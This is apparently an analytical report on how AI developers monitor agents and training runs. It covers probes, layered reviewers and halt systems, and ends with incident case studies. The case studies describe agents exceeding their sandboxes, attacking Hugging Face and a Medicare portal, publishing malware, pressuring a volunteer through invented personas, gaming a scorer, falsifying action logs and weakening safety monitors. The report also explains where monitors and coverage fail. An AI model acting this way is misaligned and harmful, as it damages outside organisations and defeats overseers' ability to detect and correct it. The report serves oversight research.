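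However, the researchers worked out these measures from the finished network, so nobody could have used them as a warning the first time. The measures also depended on the task having a simple mathematical structure. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures of hidden progress that need no knowledge of the task, but acknowledges that they are harder to interpret. A developer might learn from them that a network was about to generalise without learning what it would be able to do. Finding flaws in a web server probably draws on many separate skills, and no one has an equivalent of the rotation formula for it.

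### Following larger models through training

Larger language models also develop some internal mechanisms quite suddenly. One example is the induction head, a component that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, it predicts B when A appears again. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which these components formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. During the same period, the loss showed a small bump and the models' use of earlier text improved sharply. An observer who saw only the bump could not have known what the model had learned.

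Newer tools can follow thousands of features at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains a single dictionary of features on several checkpoints of one model so that researchers can compare a feature's importance at each. In Pythia, a family of open models, a feature for the word ending "-ans" had over half of its total measured effect at the checkpoint after 1 billion training tokens and only 15% at the one after 286 billion. Such changes help explain how models learn language, but they are far from evidence of a dangerous skill.

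Probes can also estimate a checkpoint's test performance from its activations, which could be faster than running the tests. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained a probe on an early checkpoint of Apertus-8B, at step 400,000, and applied it unchanged to the last, at step 2,627,000. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.74, so the representation it relied on had survived another 2.2 million steps of training. That is accurate enough to help decide when to run a full test, but not to replace the test.

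The work closest to what a safety team would want is *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), which looks for precursors of reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Its probes track whether a model can tell that a solution is wrong, whether it can predict that the scoring program will accept the solution anyway, and whether it is reasoning about how to exploit that mismatch. The researchers show every checkpoint the same solutions and record its activations before it answers, so that changes in the measurements reflect changes in the model rather than in what it wrote. Across checkpoints, their measures of these precursors predicted misbehaviour on other kinds of task.

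Fine-tuning can also change a model's character, and a similar method can track this. Barez and colleagues describe "persona vectors", directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Movement along one of these directions during fine-tuning correlates strongly with the change in behaviour. Developers can also use the vectors before fine-tuning to find training examples likely to produce an unwanted trait.

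Nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective. Researchers usually know which ability appeared and when before they search earlier checkpoints for signs of it. This makes success look easier than it is in practice, because among thousands of features, some will rise by chance before almost any event. A fair test would fix the measure and the alarm threshold before training, then count the correct warnings and the false alarms. Barez and colleagues know of no published system that monitors a large training run, intervenes when a measure leaves its allowed range, and checks the result.

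### Foundation, extra layer or impossibility

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set an ambitious goal for the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most of a model's problems by 2027, including tendencies to lie or seek power, and compared the goal to a brain scan. If interpretability could do this, monitoring would depend much less on what models write or how they behave in tests. At the end of 2026, published methods are still far from that standard.

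Neel Nanda, who led the grokking study and heads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that no current approach, whether based on a model's internals or its behaviour, is likely to show with high confidence that a very capable system isn't deceptive. He still considers interpretability worthwhile as one of several imperfect layers of protection.

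How much a layer adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the others. If a text monitor misses 20% of bad actions and a probe independently misses 40%, only 8% get past both. If the probe catches only actions that the text monitor would have caught anyway, 20% still get past both. Anthropic found that its probe and language model made fairly independent mistakes, which supports Nanda's position, at least for dangerous requests.

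Yampolskiy thinks interpretability has limits that better tools cannot remove. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) calls a system unexplainable if, for some of its decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. A system is incomprehensible if, for some of its decisions, no human can completely understand an accurate explanation.

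His example is a network that approves or rejects mortgages based on 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that includes every fact and weight is accurate but useless, while one that includes only the two most important facts omits 98 others that affected the decision. He supports this with a counting argument from data compression. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He argues that some decisions likewise have no complete explanation simpler than the model itself.

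The counting argument shows that some strings can't be compressed, but the decisions people care about may not be among them. A monitor also rarely needs a complete explanation. A regulator checking whether the mortgage network discriminates by race, for example, can ignore most of the 100 weights. The probes in Gemini and Claude catch many dangerous requests, even though they explain almost nothing about how those models work.

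Brcic and Yampolskiy class both unexplainability and incomprehensibility as unproved. The arguments for them treat an explanation as a kind of mathematical proof, so they are more of a problem for anyone who hopes to certify a system by understanding all of it. An advanced model might use concepts that people have no words for. The specialists AISI interviewed disagreed about how common such concepts will be and how much they will matter.

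### Capabilities that nobody has named

No current method can reliably reveal a capability that nobody has thought to look for. To train a probe, researchers must first choose a property and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder may find an unexpected feature, and comparing two checkpoints may show that something has changed, but a researcher still has to work out what the finding means. A feature for viruses, for example, might show only that the model recognises the subject, not that it can design a virus.

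Some newer tools describe a model's activations in ordinary language, which in principle could reveal a subject that the investigators hadn't considered. One type, the natural-language autoencoder, writes a description and checks it by having a second network reconstruct the activations from it. Dingeto tested a publicly released version by changing individual claims in its descriptions. Only about 2% of the specific claims made a detectable difference to the reconstruction. The test probably misses some claims that matter, but it suggests that a description can get the general subject right and the details wrong. An investigator looking for an unknown skill would need the details.

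A more basic obstacle is also that activations exist only while a model is processing something, so a skill that the input doesn't call for may not show up in them, just as a year of conversation in English may not reveal that someone speaks Portuguese. The weights do contain whatever produces the skill, but nobody can yet read a list of abilities from the weights of a large model, and work on undetectable backdoors suggests that some deliberately hidden behaviour could escape even a full inspection. Investigators therefore still need to test models on many kinds of task, and interpretability can help them choose which ones.

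## Monitoring systems in use at AI companies

Some AI companies already monitor much of what their own agents do, mostly by having one AI model check the work of another. They use methods that researchers tested in experiments, mainly probes and language models that read an agent's actions and reasoning. In daily use, a monitor must also be cheap enough to run on nearly everything and raise few enough false alarms for staff to handle.

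### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's monitoring system, as the company described it on October 29, 2026, has four automated layers, with people at the end. The bottom layer consists of activation probes, which pick out activity that deserves a closer look. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the probes run on every token the model produces.

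Three more layers sit above the probes: a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. The higher layers are more sophisticated and use more compute. They check the monitored agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a folder of experimental results. A reviewer can tell from the transcript that the user never asked for this. How serious the deletion is depends on facts outside the transcript, such as who owned the folder and whether a backup exists. An investigating agent with access to company records could check these facts before anyone alerts an engineer.

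A monitor's effectiveness also depends on how much of the agent's work it considers at once. In July, OpenAI reported that a model built for very long tasks could take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. It therefore built a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

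An earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring used GPT-5.4 as the reviewer. By March 2026 it had covered tens of millions of internal sessions, and each common type of misbehaviour appeared in less than 1% of traffic, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a newsletter article. Since 1% of ten million sessions is 100,000, even a rate well below 1% can mean thousands of cases.

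### Monitoring a model in training

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November risk document, explains that the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during the research stage because it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. A model in training has not been through all its safety training and reviews. Researchers may also use it on a larger scale than customers do. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes math problem. Training also involves enormous numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

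Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal deployment and reinforcement learning runs for frontier models, and did not cover some other work in which models used tools. In August, the company began requiring the layered system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. By November, 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI was monitoring all frontier-model inference in research. Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens constantly in reinforcement learning as the model attempts tasks.

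Inference doesn't happen in ordinary pretraining, so a monitor for theft or sabotage has nothing to examine. Developers still depend on the loss and checkpoint tests for that part of training, so even monitoring all inference would not continuously track everything a model learns.

When an alarm goes off during training, developers also have to decide what to do with the model. Penalising the reasoning that set off the alarm risks teaching the model to leave such reasoning out, as OpenAI's experiments showed. Repairing the task that rewarded the bad behaviour is safer. In one risk report, Anthropic lists monitoring its training environments and making them less risky among its precautions.

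### From an alarm to a halt

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because when an agent's action is hard to interpret, the activity stops while people debate it.

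OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that staff use to stop models. It connects to every research inference workload and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher built a stop function into an experiment. If the system itself fails, the models stop too. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay arises because the machines store their permission to run for a short time instead of checking it continuously. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

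Deciding to halt an AI system can take much longer than halting it. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule from August applied to this alarm, the pause came more than an hour late. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

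An agent that takes one action every two seconds can take about 17 in 35 seconds, 900 in half an hour and 4,500 in two and a half hours. A group of 10,000 such agents could take 175,000 actions in 35 seconds. Monitoring with these delays can stop a long campaign or limit the damage, but it can't prevent a single quick action. Preventing one requires controls that work before the action takes effect, such as a sandbox with no route to the internet. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, also has a control of this type, a program called Auto-Review that assesses risky-looking operations and refers them back to the user. OpenAI requires its staff to use Auto-Review by default.

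### Ten million runs and a hundred harmful ones

Serious misconduct is probably rare, so most alarms can be false even when a monitor is very accurate. Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 90 of the harmful runs and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year for one person.

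In general, the share of alarms that are real is

tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

where t is the true positive rate, f is the false positive rate and π is the share of runs that are harmful. For half the alarms in this example to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one false alarm in 111,000 innocent runs. For comparison, Anthropic's classifier for weapons-related requests flagged 0.05% of exchanges in its trial on real traffic, about 55 times as many.

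A second monitor that checks only what the first one flags can help enormously, provided the two make different mistakes.

| Arrangement | Harmful runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The same monitor, then an independent one (90%, 1%) | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| The same monitor, then one that repeats 20% of its false alarms | 81 | about 2,000 | 4% |
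| A lenient first monitor (98%, 2%), then a strict independent one (92%, 0.1%) | 90 | about 200 | 31% |

The setup in the second row cuts checking from 1,700 hours to 30 but misses nine more runs. The setup in the last row saves most of that time without missing those nine, because its first monitor escalates readily and so misses very little harm, and the second monitor removes the false alarms. This is a good reason to make the first monitor a probe that takes little compute and to set it to escalate readily.

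Real monitors are unlikely to be fully independent. If a security engineer asks an agent to attack the company's own test server, a monitor may flag the run because it really is an attack, and a second model reading the same transcript may well make the same mistake. An investigator that can check whether the engineer had permission is more likely to correct it, so gathering more evidence can help more than adding another monitor that reads the same transcript.

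Companies have a financial reason to adopt the same design, in which the expensive reviewer reads only what the probe passes on. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored, though the figure varied a lot between workloads. That is a considerable expense for a company running thousands of agents, and it gives less safety-minded competitors an incentive to monitor less.

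### How much gets checked, and who can tell

A monitor can catch harmful runs only in the activity it examines. If harmful runs are spread evenly across all activity, the share caught is the monitor's coverage (the share of activity it examines) multiplied by its true positive rate. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90% would catch about 85% of harmful runs at 94% coverage and 9% at 10% coverage.

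The best outside evidence on coverage comes from a three-week exercise in July and August. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. One of their main aims was to estimate the share of agent activity that was monitored (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). METR estimated that the monitors covered 99.2% of internal Codex traffic, but only about 75% to 94% of agent traffic that reached comparable models through another internal interface (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*). These figures describe the system before the August expansion. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all internal use in which frontier models have tools, and most other use inside and outside the company.

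Anthropic started with much lower coverage. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* has headings on automatic monitoring of staff use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on monitoring of proposed code changes. By early 2026, according to the newsletter Savvymonk, the automatic monitor examined at least 10% of prompts for most employees, and a Claude Opus 4.5 supervisor flagged roughly 10,000 code edits and commands a week. If each took five minutes to review, that would be full-time work for about 21 people, so the company would need some further way to sort them.

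If 10% of prompts are sampled at random, the monitor has over a 99% chance of examining at least one prompt in a 50-prompt session. Sampling is therefore more effective for behaviour that an agent repeats than for an act confined to a single prompt, which has only a 10% chance of being examined. Anthropic has since raised its coverage. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that monitoring now extends to most internal agent use of frontier models, in addition to high-risk training and evaluations. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

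| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | All reinforcement learning with tools, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitors training environments |
| Staff use | All frontier-model use with tools | Most agent use of frontier models |
| Customer use | Monitors most use; investigates misuse afterwards | Classifiers on released models |
| Delay | Alerts within 30 minutes as a target; halt within 35 seconds of a decision | Reviews agents' actions afterwards |
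| Disclosure | Describes its layers and publishes cases of misbehaviour | Publishes risk reports and results on simulated attacks |

Google DeepMind has described the probes that screen requests to Gemini, but these look for dangerous users rather than misbehaving agents. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, knows of no company except OpenAI and Anthropic that has published information about "offline" monitoring of internal agents, meaning review after the agent has acted.

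GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that even the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are insufficient for outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works. Both companies test their monitors on simulated attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters may discard some before a person sees them. If the monitors flag 90%, the filters keep 70% of those, and human reviewers recognise 80% of what reaches them, the company responds to only about 50% of the attacks. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees independently flagged. That would be impressive if employees noticed subtle misconduct, but they may notice only obvious cases.

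GovAI wants companies to publish their monitoring coverage for each type of deployment, the share of simulated attacks that reach human reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also asks them to make the simulated attacks realistic, because the figures mean little otherwise. A company could meet most of these requests without revealing how its monitors work.

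Outsiders would still have to trust the company's numbers. To address this, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators inside the company check six claims. The first is that monitors cover every setting in which staff use the models. Another is that the monitors can be trusted, which isn't obvious when a developer builds them from its own models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to monitor agents on its infrastructure and to help develop later models. They tested whether an audit could catch a model with the goal of sabotaging the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that had this goal and did not wrongly flag either of the two that lacked it. The test was easier because the researchers had not trained the three models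 to conceal anything.

Companies also choose which discoveries to make public. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, set out a voluntary reporting process and included six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Any employee can propose a case for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. The published cases give outsiders useful examples, but they don't show how often such behaviour occurs, because they depend on what the company noticed and chose to release.

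### Estimating rates and misses

Unlike a list of incidents, records of real use include the total number of sessions, so a company can work out how common a behaviour is and whether a new model does it less. Studying real use also helps avoid evaluation awareness, which is partly why *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studies real coding sessions.

The share of sessions that a monitor flags is not the share in which something went wrong, however. If r is the share flagged, the true share is

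π = (r − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a monitor with the accuracy assumed above (t = 90%, f = 0.1%) flags 3% of runs for some common fault. The estimated true rate is 3.2% whether the calculation uses a false positive rate of 0.1% or 0.08%. The same error matters much more when harmful runs are rare. In the example of 100 harmful runs in 10 million, the monitor flags about 0.101% of runs, and using 0.08% instead of the correct 0.1% gives an estimate of about 2,300 harmful runs, which is too inaccurate to be useful.

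Investigating every alarm would remove false alarms from the count but wouldn't show how many harmful runs the monitor had missed. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system.

An audit can include a random sample of activity that no monitor flagged. This works well for common faults that the monitors overlook, but badly for rare ones. If the monitor missed ten harmful runs in 10 million, an auditor who read 100,000 unflagged runs would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one. An auditor who read 3,000 and found nothing could conclude only that the monitor had probably missed fewer than 10,000. A company therefore has to rely mainly on simulated attacks for rare misconduct.

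OpenAI's alignment researchers look for types of failure that nobody thought to monitor for by having reasoning models study how users react in real conversations. A user who rephrases a question three times or quietly redoes the work may be showing that the model failed, even without realising it. Because the method relies on users' reactions, it has much less evidence to use when an agent works unattended for a day.

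None of these records can show that a model lacks an ability, no matter how many sessions they cover, because users may never have given the model a task that requires it.

### Long projects and private conversations

Harm can also build up over many sessions, none of which looks alarming alone. After releasing a model, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misbehaviour by the model and for people who misuse it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. 日本時事新聞 reports that these investigations can combine information from several accounts.

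Combining evidence across sessions can help a lot. Suppose a faint sign is twice as common in sessions from harmful projects as in innocent ones. Seeing it once is weak evidence, but seeing it in ten sessions by the same person multiplies the odds that the person has a harmful project by 2^10, or about 1,000, if the sessions are independent. If one user in 100,000 has a harmful project, the probability for this person rises to about 1%. That is enough to justify a closer look, although about 99 in 100 such people would be innocent.

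Investigations like this require the company to keep conversations and link them to individuals. This is fairly uncontroversial for staff working on company systems, but customers discuss their illnesses and their employers' secrets. A company that deletes conversations quickly protects its customers' privacy better but has less to examine when a pattern emerges later.

BestHub's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Monitor Frontier AI Agent Behavior* lists Anthropic's Clio among the available monitoring tools. Clio is a partial compromise between monitoring and privacy. It uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so analysts can study the groups without reading what any one person wrote. This suits questions about how large numbers of people use a model, but investigating a particular suspect eventually requires someone to look at that person's conversations.

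### Models that anyone can download

Probes, reviewers and a central stop button all depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. If the developer releases the weights openly, other people can run the model without the monitors, and the developer cannot watch or halt their copies.

Others can take over some of the monitoring of an open-weight model. A cloud company that hosts the model can monitor its customers' use, and a bank that runs it on its own machines can check what its agents do. But each sees only its own share of the use, and nobody sees what happens on a private computer. Because nobody knows the total number of runs, nobody can calculate how often the model causes harm across all its copies. The developer can gather evidence under its own control only before release.

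## Incidents that monitoring missed or caught late

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents in their own tests or training runs had acted against outside organisations. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, they could have watched everything these agents did, but they took between three days and about seven months to notice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

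The best-documented case began as a test of hacking ability. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal service they all used. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.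 They attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Impossible tasks were an important cause. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and hoped to learn how it worked from Hugging Face's systems. They believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the effort gained them nothing.

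OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alarm did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and the message board, and decided that the test could continue |
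| July 4–5 | The internal service crashed, and a monitoring system raised an alert | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Agents regained internet access, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | None |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
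| July 19–20 | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack nine days after the first breach of Hugging Face's systems on July 11. The June 27 alarm came two weeks before that breach. Stopping the test then might not have prevented the attack, because the research model had been learning to use unauthorised channels during training, but it would have given staff a reason to investigate the message board before resuming testing.

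The final alarm was also partly luck, because a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems triggered it, and that intrusion played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not broken into those systems, OpenAI would probably have learned of its involvement from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

### What OpenAI's monitors were watching

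OpenAI's security tools monitored for suspicious network and account activity. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which check for misaligned behaviour, covered many training runs and most internal coding work but did not run on these evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the monitoring inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the test.

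The missing monitors would have had plenty of evidence to detect, because agents wrote openly about cheating, and some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised before going ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but may partly reflect hindsight, since during the investigation OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their remit. A page would also have helped only if somebody had stopped the test, which the staff on call in June chose not to do.

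The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had made the record show a different command or result from the real one. These were small, obvious trials, and the agents said they aimed to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, and anyone relying on logs of an agent's actions needs to know which record is accurate.

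In a later review of a training run behind the research model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but that more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A monitor that counted cases without grading them by severity would have missed this increase.

Even the investigation depended on AI monitors. The message board's records had about 1.2 million relevant entries, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, which cost roughly $400,000, although the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They found no case of it lying to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

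### The Medicare portal

On June 19, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent obtained both public and non-public files, according to the Australian government (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

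Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents released in parliament. Its account of the events in June mentions no alarm. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

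Services Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find it and at least 29 more to send an email. Perfect monitoring could have removed only the first delay.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past test runs, prompted by OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21. Within two days, the company found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the access either.

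The prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, believed this too, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one test, the target's name matched a real website's domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its engineers had chosen it as a fictional name. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

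The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

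In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic later tested its newer monitors on records of the incident. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviews the chain of thought afterwards would have missed it. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and this reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

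Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it took the model's statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual results without the preceding reasoning. A developer could therefore have one monitor read the agent's reasoning and another read only its actions and their results.

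### AISI's own test

AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access so that its tests would reflect what a capable attacker could do. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

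The activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, when a general security tool detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes of the alert, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI, but the tool had reacted to the use of an anonymity network rather than the deception, which had been going on for days. It might not have detected an agent that deceived the same people over an ordinary connection.

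AISI had no monitor designed to follow the evaluation itself. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admits it didn't reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved. It is now introducing real-time monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, and tightening controls on internet access.

### Which failures were most common

| Incident | Monitoring at the time | What failed | Time to discovery |
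|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Security alarms, but no chain-of-thought monitoring | No suitable monitor; alarm not acted on; wrong belief that the sandbox was sealed | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | No alarm reported | Probably no suitable monitor | Up to 54 days |
| Anthropic, first three | No live monitoring of test logs | No suitable monitor; wrong belief about internet access | Over 2 months for the earliest |
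| Anthropic, fourth | No live monitoring of test logs | The same, and a later search that missed it | About 7 months |
| AISI | General security alarms | No suitable monitor | Up to 3 days |

The most common failure was that no monitor followed what the agents were doing. A wrong belief about the environment often led to this, because people who think a test is sealed off have little reason to watch it closely. Staff didn't act on an alarm in only one incident, but that was probably the most damaging failure, since OpenAI already had a link to the message board two weeks before the attack.

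None of these incidents happened because a live monitor examined the agents' behaviour and wrongly cleared it. The closest examples are Anthropic's incomplete first search and the monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning would have persuaded. Such failures may become more common as companies install the monitors that were missing. Agents can also make the monitors that watch them less reliable. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine work.

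Better interpretability would have made little difference in most of these cases, because the problem was already visible in the agents' text and actions. Mythos 5 is a possible exception. Anthropic's interpretability work suggested that what the model wrote might have been inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state, but the evidence was weak and came months too late to help. A reliable probe for such mismatches could have corrected the monitor that accepted what the model wrote as true.

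Wider coverage would have helped much more if it included the riskiest work. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its agents' activity and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs it examines. The monitor catches about 86% of all harmful runs if they are spread evenly, but only 45% if half of them occur in the unmonitored 5%. Hacking tests could produce such a concentration because testers remove the usual safeguards and ask the model to attack something. OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests like these as part of its expanded system.

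### What case reports leave out

A list of incidents can't show how often agents misbehave without the total number of runs. AISI's report is unusual in giving that total, and its figures imply that 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol involved unsanctioned actions. But the runs weren't independent, because they all used closely related challenges and some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

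Dividing incidents by the total number of transcripts can also mislead. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the 481 million transcripts it eventually searched. Its first search found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 24,000. The second rate is more relevant to hacking tests because most of the larger set came from other kinds of work, but neither rate applies to ordinary use.

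The number of known incidents also depends on how much companies search for them. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and it found the fourth incident while preparing for an outside investigation. The cluster of disclosures between July and September therefore partly reflects more searching, and does not by itself show that agents suddenly became more dangerous.

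Outsiders usually hear about an incident only if the company decides to tell them. But in early September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. They had reconstructed deleted pages from the site's public edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The researchers could find this case because the agents had written on a public website, but they couldn't have searched OpenAI's internal records the same way.

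The voluntary framework that OpenAI published later that month makes disclosure more regular, but the company still chooses which cases to release. If the number of reports falls, outsiders won't be able to tell whether its agents are behaving better or its monitors are detecting less.

Published reports may also leave the causes of an incident unclear. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether training reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation at OpenAI covered neither question.

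Incidents that nobody has found may differ from the known ones. Searching old transcripts works best when an agent has plainly recorded its misconduct in its reasoning or commands. It is less likely to reveal agents that reason without writing their reasoning down, or that do harm through actions that look routine. The known cases may therefore overstate how well monitors that read text would work against all misconduct.

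## Laws and proposals that depend on monitoring

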